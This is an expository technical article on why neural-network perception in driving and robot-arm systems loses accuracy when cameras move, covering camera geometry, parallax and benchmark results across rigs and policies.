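# Why neural-network perception is hard to make invariant to camera position

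## What does it mean for a perception model to be invariant to camera position?

A perception model is a neural network that turns camera images into a description of the surroundings, such as where the other cars are, which way they face, and where the road ends. The model is invariant to camera position if this description stays the same when the camera moves and the scene does not. Cars and robots need something close to this invariance because engineers usually train a model on images from one arrangement of cameras and then run it on machines with a different one.

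Suppose a manufacturer trains a detector, a network that finds objects and reports their positions, on data from a subcompact car and then installs it on an SUV. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) tests this case in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Two sets of six cameras recorded the same moments, with identical streets, weather, traffic and lenses. One set was at SUV positions. The other was 50 cm lower, with the front and rear cameras 90 cm closer together and the left and right cameras 20 cm closer together. Detectors trained on either set lost accuracy on the other, by an average of almost 0.2 in mean average precision (mAP), a detection score that runs from 0 to 1.

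Differences between vehicle types are the most obvious cause of shifts in camera position. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (Bader, Eberhardt et al., 2026) traces them to vehicle segment, packaging constraints, cost targets and updates between model generations, which change where a fleet's cameras sit and sometimes how many there are. Smaller shifts occur within a single car model because fitters mount each camera within some tolerance, brackets loosen with wear, and a minor collision can bend a bracket.

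### The camera model

The usual mathematical description of a camera is the pinhole model, in which every ray of light passes through one point, the camera's centre, and lands on a flat image. Let X, Y and Z be the distances in metres from the camera's centre to some point in the scene, measured to the right, downwards and forwards. The point then appears at the pixel

u = f X / Z + u₀,  v = f Y / Z + v₀.

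Here f is the focal length in pixels, and (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image. These numbers are the camera's intrinsics, usually written as a 3×3 matrix K with rows (f, 0, u₀), (0, f, v₀) and (0, 0, 1). Dividing by Z makes distant things appear smaller and discards depth, since all points along one ray land on the same pixel. Real lenses bend the rays somewhat, so engineers normally measure and correct this distortion before applying the model.

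A camera's extrinsics are three numbers for its position and three for its orientation, measured in the ego frame, a coordinate system fixed to the vehicle or robot. A rig is the full set of cameras on a vehicle, including their number, extrinsics and intrinsics. Many driving models combine the images from a whole rig into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down map in the ego frame. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (Philion and Fidler, 2020), which introduced one of the early networks of this kind, points out how different this is from ordinary computer vision. An image classifier's output has no coordinates, and a conventional object detector draws boxes on its input image. A driving system receives several images, each with its own coordinate frame, and must give its output in the ego frame.

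Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models*, use a compact notation for all this in their work on robot arms. They write the image as

o = h(s, c),

where s is the physical state of the scene and the robot, c the parameters of the camera, and h the process that forms the image. Two values of c with the same s give two pictures of one state of the world. In what follows c mostly means the extrinsics, because the intrinsics change only when somebody changes the lens, the sensor or the image format.

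### Outputs that stay fixed and outputs that change

Write F for the model. It is invariant over a range of camera positions if

F(h(s, c)) = F(h(s, c′))

for every scene s and every two positions c and c′ in that range. This is the right demand for an output in the ego frame. A car 12 m ahead of the bumper is 12 m ahead of it wherever the camera sits, and the same goes for a lane boundary on a BEV map.

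A model whose output is in image coordinates should be equivariant to camera position rather than invariant, meaning that its output should change in a known way when the camera moves. For example, if the camera tilts upwards, a box around a car should move down with the car's pixels. Formally, F(h(s, c′)) = T(F(h(s, c))), where F is the model, h(s, c) is the image of scene s from camera c, and T is the transformation that corresponds to the move from c to c′.

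Training a perception model for invariance does real damage when it covers outputs that should change with the camera. Huang and colleagues study world action models, networks that predict both a robot's next movements and the next camera image. The predicted image must change with the camera, but the movements should not, because they are in coordinates fixed to the robot's base. One way to train for invariance is to show the network the same state from two cameras and add a penalty, weighted by λ, for any difference between the two outputs. Huang and colleagues proved that if the penalty also covers the predicted images, a network that minimises the combined prediction error and penalty shrinks the difference between the two views to 1/(1 + 4λ) of its true size. For λ = 2 that is one ninth, or 0.111, and they measured 0.116 in a small test network. In a brief trial on a full-size model,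 the predicted images blurred towards an average of the two views. They also note that which outputs should be invariant depends on convention, since some robot systems express movements in camera coordinates, and those movements should change with the camera.

A model can also receive c as an extra input. The requirement then becomes F(h(s, c), c) = F(h(s, c′), c′), so the model must give different answers to identical images if the cameras differ. For example, if a level camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is 1.2 m above a flat road, a car's tyre that touches the road 100 pixels below the horizon is 1,000 × 1.2 / 100 = 12 m away. If the camera is 50 cm higher, a tyre at the same place in the image is 17 m away. A network that had learned only the first relation would estimate that the car was 5 m too close, though other cues, such as the car's apparent size, may well make the actual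 error smaller. A network that receives the camera's height at least has the number it needs to correct the estimate.

The simplest way to use c is to run an ordinary detector on each image and then rotate and translate each detection into the ego frame with the known extrinsics. Philion and Fidler list three symmetries of this procedure. If the contents of an image shift, the detections shift with them. The order of the cameras makes no difference. For a given image, the detector finds the same objects wherever on the car the camera was, while their reported positions move with the extrinsics. This third symmetry does not establish invariance to camera position, because it compares F(o, c) with F(o, c′) for the same image o, and moving a real camera also changes the image. The extrinsics account for the change of frame, but the detector still has to handle the new image.

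### Rotation and translation

How different the new picture is depends on whether the camera turned or travelled. Take a pixel p, written as the column (u, v, 1), that shows a point at depth Z. Relative to the camera, the point lies at Z K⁻¹ p. Now let the camera move, so that a point with the old coordinates **x** has the new coordinates R**x** + t, where R is a rotation matrix and t a vector of three lengths. Up to a scale factor, which the division by depth removes, the point's new pixel is

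p′ ~ K R K⁻¹ p + K t / Z.

If the camera only turns about its own centre, t is zero and the second term vanishes. The remaining 3×3 matrix, K R K⁻¹, is a homography that maps each pixel of the old image to its place in the new one. It does not depend on depth, so the mapping is exact for any scene, flat or not, as Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a tilt of 1° moves the middle of the image by about 17 pixels, whether the object there is 5 m or 50 m away. Anyone who knows the angle can warp the image back, except for a strip at the edge that has left the frame. But an unnoticed turn of 1° to the side misplaces an object 50 m away by about 0.9 m.

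When the camera's centre moves, the second term stays, and it contains the depth Z. At the same focal length of 1,000 pixels, moving the camera 0.3 m sideways shifts a point in the image by 1,000 × 0.3 / Z pixels, which is 60 pixels at 5 m and 6 pixels at 50 m. (The cameras on the base rig in the benchmark of Bader and colleagues have roughly this focal length, with 65° of view across 1,280 pixels.) This unequal shift is called parallax. A warp that returns the near point to its original position moves the far one 54 pixels out of place, so no single warp of the image undoes the move. Correcting each pixel separately would require its depth, which a single image does not contain. Even depth would not be enough, because the moved camera also records surfaces that nearer objects hid before, and rearranging the old pixels cannot supply them.

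Flat surfaces are an exception. If all visible points lie on a plane with normal n and offset d, each pixel's depth follows from its position in the image, and the two terms combine into K (R − t nᵀ/d) K⁻¹, which is again a homography. Road markings and traffic signs are nearly flat, and Durand and colleagues base formal proofs on the planar case. As the plane moves toward infinity, the term with t vanishes. The documentation for OpenCV, a widely used vision library, therefore treats a rotating camera as one viewing a plane at infinity. Very distant scenery behaves much the same way in practice. At 300 m, the sideways move of 0.3 m shifts a point by one pixel.

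Moving a camera from a subcompact to an SUV is almost entirely a translation, and much of what matters in traffic is close to the camera, so no fixed correction of the image can undo the change.

### What one can reasonably ask for

Exact invariance is an unreasonable requirement because cameras in different places record different things. From a lower camera, a parked car hides more of the street behind it. In Embacher and colleagues' experiment, detectors trained and tested on the subcompact's cameras scored about 0.03 mAP lower than detectors trained and tested on the SUV's, which the researchers attribute to occlusion. The reference labels can also differ between rigs. Bader and colleagues label only objects that are sufficiently visible to the rig, and the same drives give 179,926 labelled objects with ten cameras and 159,907 with six. A model that matched the labels on both rigs would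 therefore fail a test that required identical output.

An older theoretical result also limits what a function of a single image can achieve without c. Moses and Ullman, in *Limitations of Non Model-Based Recognition Schemes*, proved that a function is constant if, for every possible object, it gives the same value for all views of that object. If two objects look alike from some direction, the function has to give both the same value. A third object that shares a view with the second must then have that value too, and chains of shared views connect any two objects. The result holds even if the function errs on up to about 14 per cent of viewing directions. Moses and Ullman worked with sets of points and a projection without perspective, but Burns, Weiss and Riseman (1993), in *View variation of point-set and line-segment features*, established that no general invariants exist under true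 perspective either. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) points out that a change of viewpoint and a change of shape can deform an image in the same way, so a strict viewpoint invariant also discards shape and cannot tell one white object from another.

How much this matters for a driving system is debatable, because the theorem covers all conceivable objects, while a detector deals mainly with cars, people and bicycles. *Extracting Projective Structure from Single Perspective Views of 3D Point Sets* responds to the non-existence results by constructing invariants for two structured classes, the corners of polyhedra and objects with mirror symmetry. Moses and Ullman exempt from their result any function that depends on the particular objects it has learned, and a trained network is such a function. Invariance is therefore possible for familiar objects, but it depends on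 what the network has learned about them, and there is no reason to expect it for an object unlike anything in the training data.

Occlusion remains a problem in any case. *Visual Representations* (2014) states that no representation can remove the effect of a disturbance such as occlusion without losing other information, and proposes keeping what a given task requires. For a driving system, this suggests limiting how much the output changes rather than requiring it to stay the same. Within a stated range of camera positions, the output at position c should differ from the output at a reference position c₀ by no more than a tolerance ε, for all objects that both cameras can record. The tolerance might allow an object's reported position to shift by half a metre but not allow a visible pedestrian to be missed. Such a bound is useful only if the system is also accurate, since a detector that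 reports an empty road for every image is perfectly invariant.

Evidence that a model meets the bound varies widely in strength. Most published tests report average accuracy over the camera positions tested, such as ten heights. That average can be high even if the model misses pedestrians at one of the ten, and the tests don't cover the heights in between.

A statistical bound goes further. Testers draw camera positions at random from a stated distribution and conclude, with a stated confidence, that the probability of failure is below some figure. If 300 independent draws produce no failure, that probability is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But the bound applies to the distribution as a whole. A model that always fails in a narrow band covering half a per cent of the distribution, and nowhere else, would still pass all 300 draws about one time in five.

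Only a proof covers every camera position in a range, such as every sideways turn between 0° and 10°, including those nobody tested, so Durand and colleagues rank statistical methods below formal verification. But each of their proofs starts from a particular image and an exact formula for how that image changes as the camera moves. The formula assumes a mostly flat subject with little parallax or occlusion. A proof for one photograph of a stop sign doesn't cover another photograph, and the formula doesn't suit a street full of parked cars, which has more parallax and occlusion.

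## How much does accuracy fall when the camera is moved?

Simulation gives the cleanest measurements because a simulator can replay the same drive exactly with the cameras in different positions, so any change in accuracy comes from the cameras alone. Embacher and colleagues compared two camera rigs this way and found an average loss of almost 0.2 mAP. In June 2026, Bader and colleagues from Porsche and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology published a benchmark with 14 rigs.

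### Fourteen rigs on the same drives

Nine of the rigs differ in many ways at once. They belong to an SUV, a sports car, a fire engine and a heavy lorry, and they have between four and ten cameras with fields of view from 65° to 120°. The other five are copies of the base rig, an SUV with eight cameras, and each changes one property of the cameras: their positions, orientations, field of view or number (six in one copy, ten in another). CARLA's traffic varies between runs, so the team recorded every simulated road user's path once and replayed it for each rig. The benchmark has 115 scenes of 30 seconds, sampled twice a second, for a total of 724,500 images across all the cameras.

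The team trained four detectors on one rig at a time and tested them on the others. BEVDet and BEVFusion use the camera parameters to spread image features along each camera's rays and collect them in a BEV map, as Philion and Fidler's network does. Fast-BEV projects image features into a three-dimensional grid, and PETR adds information about 3D position to the image features themselves. For a detector trained on rig A and tested on rig B, the relative gap is

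ΔmAP_rel(A → B) = [mAP(A → A) − mAP(A → B)] / mAP(A → A).

A gap of 0 means the detector loses no accuracy on the new rig, and a gap of 1 means it loses all of it. For example, a detector that scores 0.16 on its own rig and 0.04 on another has a gap of 0.75. The formula does not separate the effect of an unfamiliar rig from that of a difficult one. If rig B sees less of the street than rig A, even an oracle (a detector trained on rig B) will score lower there, and the gap includes that difference.

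BEVDet, BEVFusion and PETR lost nearly all their accuracy when the cameras' field of view was outside what their training data covered, which was one of the worst failures in the benchmark. The controlled version of this test widens the field of view of the eight cameras from 65° to 90° without moving them. This shortens the focal length from about 1,000 pixels to 640, so a car 20 m away looks as small as a car 31 m away did in training.

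Transfers involving the fire engine or the lorry, whose size puts cameras at extreme positions, caused comparable losses, but only for Fast-BEV and PETR. BEVDet and BEVFusion transferred better to unfamiliar rigs if they had trained on one of the four rigs with the most varied cameras, which include the rigs on those two vehicles. Bader and colleagues also fitted a measure of the distance between rigs to the losses, and it ranked the difficulty of new transfers well for every detector except Fast-BEV.

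One experiment in the benchmark does measure the drop in accuracy against oracles. BEVFusion was trained on a mixture of six rigs, with the same total number of images as a single rig provides. It scored 38 per cent below the oracle on an unfamiliar SUV rig, 71 per cent below on a sports car and 48 per cent below on the lorry.

All these percentages start from low scores. On the rig they were trained on, BEVFusion averaged 0.163 mAP, BEVDet 0.155, PETR 0.149 and Fast-BEV 0.090. The networks were small, trained on at most 80 scenes, and had to detect traffic signs and traffic lights as well as road users. For Fast-BEV, a change of 0.01 mAP is a gap of 11 per cent. It is unclear whether detectors this weak lose accuracy in the same proportion as good ones. The loss after a change of lens is so large that these limitations don't matter much, but the smaller gaps are more useful for ranking rigs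 than for predicting how much accuracy a production car would lose.

### One camera, moved in small steps

Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for such experiments in *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation*. They used a single front camera in CARLA, with the camera parameters of nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset. They varied its pitch (tilt up or down) and yaw (turn to the side) from −20° to 20° in steps of 4°, and raised it by up to 30 inches (76 cm) in steps of 3 inches (7.6 cm). For five more rigs, they raised and tilted the camera together.

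For each of the 35 changed camera positions, the researchers trained an oracle model on 25,000 images from that position and compared it with a model trained only on images from the original position. Both models performed bird's-eye-view (BEV) segmentation, which marks the area that objects occupy on a map seen from above. The score is intersection over union (IoU), which measures how much the predicted and true areas overlap. They trained every model three times and tested it in a simulated town that was not in its training data.

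They tested two models. Philion and Fidler's Lift, Splat, Shoot uses the extrinsics and intrinsics to explicitly calculate where image features lie in space. Cross View Transformers (CVT) receives the same numbers as an additional input and has to learn how to use them. Both lost accuracy sharply when pitch or yaw changed slightly. In one example, CVT's IoU dropped by 17 per cent when the pitch fell by 10°.

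Raising the camera reduced accuracy relatively little for Lift, Splat, Shoot, which adds up all features in a vertical column before it draws the map. CVT lost much more accuracy. Its inputs included the camera's extrinsics, and therefore its height, but it had learned to ignore them because they never varied during training. The tolerance of Lift, Splat, Shoot may not extend to other tasks. Embacher and colleagues' 3D object detectors lost considerable accuracy when the cameras' height changed, although the spacing between the cameras also changed and may explain some of the loss.

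Yaw errors affected Lift, Splat, Shoot more predictably. When the camera was turned to the side, the predicted map was rotated by the difference in yaw, and rotating it back recovered some of the lost accuracy. Klinghoffer and colleagues found no such correction for pitch or height.

The oracles' scores also varied with camera position. Both models scored higher when trained and tested with a higher camera, although the number of objects in view stayed at about seven per image. Lift, Splat, Shoot did poorly at negative pitches even as an oracle. Some positions give a worse view or suit a particular network badly, and comparing with the score at the original position would count those differences as effects of the mismatch between training and test positions.

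The smallest rotation in the sweep is 4°, which is too coarse to represent the shifts caused by a loose bracket or installation tolerances. The sweep's range of heights does cover the difference between a subcompact and an SUV.

### Transfer between real datasets

The public driving datasets come from different camera rigs, so researchers can train a detector on one and test it on another without mounting cameras themselves. In *CoIn3D*, Kuang, Ding and colleagues (2026) did this with nuScenes, the Waymo Open Dataset and a dataset from Lyft. The table gives their results for BEVDepth, a detector that also builds a BEV map from image features. "Direct transfer" means they tested the detector on the new dataset without adapting it.

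| Trained on → tested on | Direct transfer (mAP) | Oracle (mAP) | Share of the oracle's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes → Waymo | 0.040 | 0.552 | 7% |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 0.032 | 0.475 | 7% |
| nuScenes → Lyft | 0.112 | 0.602 | 19% |
| Lyft → nuScenes | 0.102 | 0.475 | 21% |

These scores cover only cars within 50 m of the vehicle, which is why the oracles score so much higher than the detectors in the 14-rig benchmark. Other kinds of detector did no better when trained on nuScenes and tested on Waymo, with BEVFormer scoring 0.054 and PETR 0.048. BEVDepth found few cars on Waymo, and its average position error for those was 1.30 m, compared with 0.53 m for the oracle. Its average heading error was about 45°, compared with 5° for the oracle.

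Moving a detector from nuScenes to Waymo changes the cities, sensors, image processing, annotators and labeling rules as well as the camera rig. In most of these tests, for instance, Kuang and colleagues had to count nuScenes trucks, buses and trailers as cars to make the classes comparable. Bader and colleagues object to such comparisons because some accuracy would be lost between datasets even if the rigs were identical.

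The results in *CoIn3D* allow a rough estimate of how much of the drop comes from the camera rig. Kuang and colleagues' remedy, which targets camera geometry and uses no Waymo images, raised the score on Waymo from 0.040 to 0.381, two thirds of the way to the oracle. The largest single gain, from 0.041 to 0.332, came from adding a focal-length correction to training on synthetic views. So a large part of the real-world drop probably comes from the lens, as in the 14-rig benchmark, and less from where the cameras sit. The estimate is rough because the synthetic views may have helped with more than geometry. The remaining third combines geometric differences the remedy failed to correct with every other difference between the datasets.

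### Robot arms

Researchers usually measure a robot arm's success rate, the share of attempts in which it completes its task. The network that chooses the arm's movements is called a policy. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. A policy does not output object positions separately, so a misjudged position shows up only as a failed grasp or a push in the wrong direction.

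In *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained π0, a widely used vision-language-action model, on images from one viewpoint in RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The model succeeded in 65.3 per cent of attempts from that viewpoint and in 6.3 per cent after a 15° camera shift.

The 15° is measured around the robot's base, so the camera moves along an arc, about 26 cm for every metre between it and the base, and turns as it goes. The parallax makes this change much harder to handle than a 15° tilt on the spot. The policy also had no camera on the robot's wrist. Li and colleagues excluded wrist cameras because the wrist view stays the same when the outside camera moves, and a policy could rely on it. They present the result as motivation for their own remedy, and it describes the least favourable case, a policy trained from only one viewpoint.

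Their tests on a real arm are more informative. In these tests, they trained each policy with five cameras, then moved three of them around the base. Each percentage below is an average over 300 attempts at five household tasks.

| Policy | Original position | 5° | 10° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.3% | 53.3% | 39.3% | 16.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 64.7% | 52.0% | 35.7% | 14.7% |

Performance fell even with five training viewpoints, although the losses at 5° were moderate. The losses also varied widely between tasks. GR00T N1.7, a policy from the chip company Nvidia, set a basket upright in 95 per cent of attempts with the camera in its original position, 88 per cent at 5°, 37 per cent at 10° and none at 15°. But it pushed a cabbage across the table as well at 10° as at the original position. Li and colleagues' remedy raised the scores, but π0's score still fell from 79.0 per cent at the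 original position to 29.3 per cent at 15°.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of policies, testing ten VLAs and VLA variants on altered versions of LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks. They changed seven things about the tasks, one at a time. One was the camera, which they moved up to twice as far from the scene, moved around the scene by 15° to 75°, or turned on the spot by 2° to 10°.

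| Model | Original camera | Changed camera |
|---|---|---|
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four task suites | 97.6% | 57.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% |
| Nora | 87.9% | 4.0% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 0.3% |

Fei and colleagues' description of their changes as modest is fair for a turn of 2°, but hardly for a camera moved most of the way round to the side of the table. Because their scores pool all three kinds of change, they do not isolate the effect of a 15° shift and are not directly comparable with Li and colleagues' figures.

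The wrist camera accounts for much of the spread. OpenVLA-OFT kept 59.7 per cent with it and 16.8 per cent without it. In another test, Fei and colleagues replaced the outside camera's image with a black frame, and three models still completed 43 to 67 per cent of their tasks using the wrist view. So a policy may score well after a camera moves only because it can manage without that camera. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore masks the wrist view in both training and testing, which means its scores are not comparable with the usual LIBERO-Plus results.

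Fei and colleagues also credit varied training data with making policies more robust, and name π0 and π0-fast as examples. The camera results support this only for π0-fast. π0 kept 15.8 per cent, about 50 percentage points less than π0-fast.

Later work on the same benchmark shows that robustness to other changes does not carry over to camera changes. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) has the best overall score in its comparison, 87.8 per cent, but scores only 60.9 per cent when the camera changes, 14.9 points below the best competitor. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), one policy scores 88.1 per cent under sensor noise, the highest of the models compared, but only 9.8 per cent when the camera changes.

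A newer benchmark, *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), isolates the camera's effect more strictly. It tested three policies on the same 1,000 cases, keeping the initial state and random seed fixed. Each policy ran every case once with the original camera, once with a camera that had moved before the first image, and once with a camera that moved as the gripper approached its target.

| Policy | Original camera | Moved before the start | Moved during the task |
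|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

The drop varies greatly between policies. X-VLA almost always failed after the full shift, while the success rate of HiMem-WAM, a world action model, fell by less than four points. Zhang and colleagues do not attribute this difference to the type of model, since the policies also differ in size and training, and world action models as a group did no better than VLAs across the benchmark. When the camera moved a quarter as far, X-VLA succeeded in 36.0 per cent of cases from the start, about half its original rate.

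Zhang and colleagues also looked at cases that a policy solved with the original camera and with a mid-task shift, but failed when it started from the new view. X-VLA had 106 such cases, and in 74 of them its gripper never came within 18 cm of the target. HiMem-WAM had 59, and in 57 of them it got near the target before failing.

HiMem-WAM's success rate barely changed when the camera moved during the task, going from 72.5 to 72.6 per cent. But this average hides 66 failures in cases that the policy had solved with the original camera, which were offset by 67 successes in cases that it had failed. These changes need not mean that the policy has specific blind spots, because a small disturbance can change the outcome of a borderline attempt.

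Larger shifts do not always cause a collapse. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), π0.5 received four camera views of a simulated two-armed robot, and its success rate fell by about two fifths, from 48.9 to 30.1 per cent, when the viewpoint moved by 60° to 90°. That shift is several times the angle that nearly disabled π0 in Li and colleagues' single-view test. By contrast, *ViewPACT* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean success rate of 3.1 per cent on four real-robot tasks for a policy trained to copy demonstrations from one fixed view, and 68.1 per cent for the paper's own method.

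### From perception to driving

Most of the driving results above concern detections and maps. A worse map might barely affect how a car drives, but one missed vehicle might cause a collision. Stelzer, Pirklbauer and colleagues (2024) tested how moving the camera affects driving itself in *On Camera and LiDAR Positions in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They used TransFuser, a single network that turns sensor data into driving decisions, with three forward-facing cameras and a LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses.

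The study compared four arrangements of these sensors in CARLA and collected the data for all four in a single simulation run, so that differences in traffic could not affect the comparison. Every measure of driving performance fell when the test arrangement differed from the training arrangement. Training on a mixture of arrangements recovered much of the infraction score, which reflects collisions and broken traffic rules.

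Sensor position also affected driving scores when it was the same in training and testing. Sensors near or above the rear-view mirror gave better overall scores than sensors at the centre of the roof or at the very high position used in the original TransFuser set-up, which Stelzer and colleagues consider impractical for a real car. The study varied the cameras and LiDAR together, so the results don't separate the loss that would come from moving the camera alone.

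## Why does a trained network not separate camera position from the scene?

A network trained with its camera always in one place cannot learn from its data which features of the images are due to the camera and which to the scene. As before, an image is h(s, c), where s is the scene and c the camera's position. If every training image comes from the same position c₀, the training error depends only on the network's output for images h(s, c₀). A network that is correct for every camera position and one that is correct only for c₀ give the same outputs on these images, so their training errors are equal and nothing in the procedure favours the first. Statisticians call this a lack of identifiability. More images from c₀ would not help, because the two networks would agree on those too.

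The network's design and the details of training then determine which of the two we get. In most published experiments, the result is closer to the second network.

### Distance from the road surface

The simplest case is the one used earlier, a tyre that touches a flat road in view of a level camera. If the camera is at height H, the pinhole equation places the contact point f H / Z rows below the horizon, which for a level camera is the centre row v₀. Solving for the distance gives

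Z = f H / (v − v₀).

Suppose a network trains on images from a camera mounted 1.5 m high with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. It can fit all its data with the rule Z = 1,500 / (v − v₀), where the constant 1,500 is the product of height and focal length. For a contact point 50 rows below v₀, the rule correctly gives a distance of 30 m.

If the camera is raised to 1.8 m, the same car at 30 m touches the road 1,000 × 1.8 / 30 = 60 rows down, and the old rule gives 1,500 / 60 = 25 m. The estimate is too short by a sixth at every distance. If the camera stays at its original height but tilts up by 1°, the picture moves down by about 17 rows and the rule gives 22 m. A downward tilt of 1° gives 46 m. Errors from tilting grow quickly with distance, as the table of estimates shows.

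| True distance | Camera 0.3 m higher | Tilted up 1° | Tilted down 1° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 8.3 m | 8.9 m | 11.3 m |
| 30 m | 25 m | 22 m | 46 m |
| 60 m | 50 m | 35 m | 199 m |

Beyond about 86 m, the downward tilt puts the contact point above the centre row, so the rule no longer gives a positive distance.

A network could in principle correct for camera tilt from the image alone. The horizon moves in the image as the camera tilts, so a rule that counts rows from the visible horizon instead of a fixed row stays accurate. The image alone does not reveal the camera's height, because the image stays the same if that height and everything in the scene grow by the same factor. A camera at 1.8 m among cars 20 per cent larger than normal takes the same picture as a camera at 1.5 m among normal cars. To tell the two apart, the network needs a measured height or some knowledge of how big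 cars are.

Familiar size gives a second way to estimate distance. An object of true height S that appears s pixels tall is at distance Z = f S / s, where f is the focal length. This method does not depend on the camera's height, but it requires knowing S and still depends on the focal length. For ordinary cars seen by the training camera, the two methods agree, so the training data do not determine how much weight a network should give to each.

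### Which route networks take

In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested four depth-estimation networks on images from KITTI, a driving dataset whose camera is rigidly fixed to the car. They cut cars out of some images and pasted them into others, then made each car look up to three times as far away by moving it up towards the horizon, shrinking it, or both. When they only moved the car, all four networks still roughly estimated its distance. When they only shrank it, leaving its tyres in the same row of pixels, none of the four networks' distance estimates changed.

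These pictures contain contradictory cues, so the test shows only which cue dominates. The dominant cue was the one that depends on the camera's height and pitch. The networks may still have learned something about size, because their estimates became more erratic when the size was wrong.

Van Dijk and de Croon then imitated a change in camera pitch by cropping the images up to 30 pixels higher or lower, which corresponds to 2° or 3°. All four networks moved the horizon in their depth maps in the right direction, but not far enough. In van Dijk and de Croon's preprint on one of the four, MonoDepth, the horizon moved 0.71 pixels for each pixel of true shift, and 0.60 for the small natural variations in uncropped images. The networks also underestimated roll when the crops were rotated by up to 10°. Estimated distances to obstacles changed with the crop, although cropping does not alter how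 far below the horizon an obstacle appears in the image.

If a network corrected 71 per cent of the 1° tilt in the example above, it would place the car at about 27 m or 33 m, instead of the 22 m or 46 m given by the fixed rule. Partial correction is plausible because the training images held some information about pitch, though only over a small range. KITTI's camera pitched slightly as the recording car moved on its suspension and the road sloped.

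*How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* repeats the tests on DPT, a transformer network, and reports that DPT followed changes of pitch better than MonoDepth and made some use of size, although the ground contact point remained important. DPT had trained on a large mixture of datasets from different cameras before its final training on KITTI, so the improvement may come from the varied cameras rather than the architecture.

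Convolutional networks can use an object's row in the image because the image border gives them information about position. Each filter covers a small patch and applies the same weights everywhere, so without the border's influence it would respond identically to a tyre near the top of the image and one near the bottom. But networks usually surround the input to each layer with zeros so that the filters fit at the edges. A filter that overlaps the zeros responds differently, and later layers carry the difference inwards. Islam, Kowal and Jia (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, traced the position information to the border and found that networks without this padding did not encode position. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020), a standard network, VGG, trained without padding was much worse at segmenting images and at finding their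 most prominent objects, tasks where position is useful. Transformers don't need the border, because each image patch arrives with a code for its location.

Networks can also be sensitive to position where this is unwanted. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) moved ordinary photographs by at most one pixel and chose the best and worst shift for each image. The average precision of three detectors differed by 5.1 to 8.1 percentage points between the best and worst shifts. This spread overstates the loss to expect from a random shift, and padding is only one of its causes. The spread fell by about 30 per cent when the features were smoothed before the network reduced their resolution.

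Removing position information from a driving network would be a poor remedy, though. *GenDepth* (2023) argues that ignoring vertical image position is impossible and undesirable for a ground vehicle, and *GVDepth* (2024) describes it as a more fundamental cue than object size. The image row is informative as long as the network combines it with the camera's current height and pitch.

### Opposite errors when the height changes

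In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) varied only the camera's height. They trained GUP Net, which detects objects in 3D from a single image, in the CARLA simulator with the camera at car height, then tested it at heights from 0.70 m lower to 0.76 m higher. Their main score was average precision, counting a detection as correct only if its 3D box overlapped the true one by at least 70 per cent. The score fell from 53.8 per cent at the original height to 9.5 per cent at the lowest position and 7.2 per cent at the highest. Models trained at those two heights scored 71.0 and 62.3 per cent.

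Distance was the largest source of error. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the detector's distance estimates with the true distances, the score at the highest camera position rose from 7.2 to 39.0 per cent. Correcting the boxes' dimensions made no difference.

GUP Net regresses distance, meaning that it learns to output a distance directly from the image. To predict how such a network errs, Kumar and colleagues assume that its estimate falls in a straight line as the object appears lower in the image:

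Ẑ = Z_max − β (v − v₀), with β > 0.

Raising the camera by ΔH moves an object at distance Z down by f ΔH / Z rows, which changes the distance estimate by −β f ΔH / Z. The network should therefore underestimate distances from a higher camera and overestimate them from a lower one. The measured errors had these signs, averaging −0.63 m at the highest position and +0.53 m at the lowest.

The size of the errors suggests that GUP Net did not rely on the row alone. If a camera about 1.5 m high were raised by 0.76 m, the fixed rule would place a car that is 20 m away at only 13 m, an error of 7 m. The measured average error is far smaller, even allowing for its restriction to objects whose boxes in the image were well placed. Errors of the measured size are still enough to ruin a score that requires 70 per cent overlap.

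The alternative is to compute distance from the ground. The network finds the image row where the object touches the road, and the formula Z = f H / (v − v₀) converts that row into a distance using the camera's actual height. Kumar and colleagues offer a proof that this method errs the other way, overestimating distance by about f ΔH / (v − v₀) when the camera rises. The proof relies on a questionable approximation, which uses the new height in the numerator but ignores the contact point's movement in the denominator because ΔH / Z is small. That movement matters because ΔH / Z is added to H / Z, which is also small. In the earlier example, the complete formula gives the exact distance, 1,800 / 60 = 30 m, whereas the approximation gives 1,800 / 50 = 36 m.

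Yet the experiment did show the predicted trend. A version of the detector that used only ground-based distance overestimated by 0.55 m on average at the highest camera position and underestimated by 0.80 m at the lowest. This may be because the network places contact points too close to the image rows where they lay in training. The formula would then combine the new camera height with a row suited to the training height, which is the case the approximation describes. Kumar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

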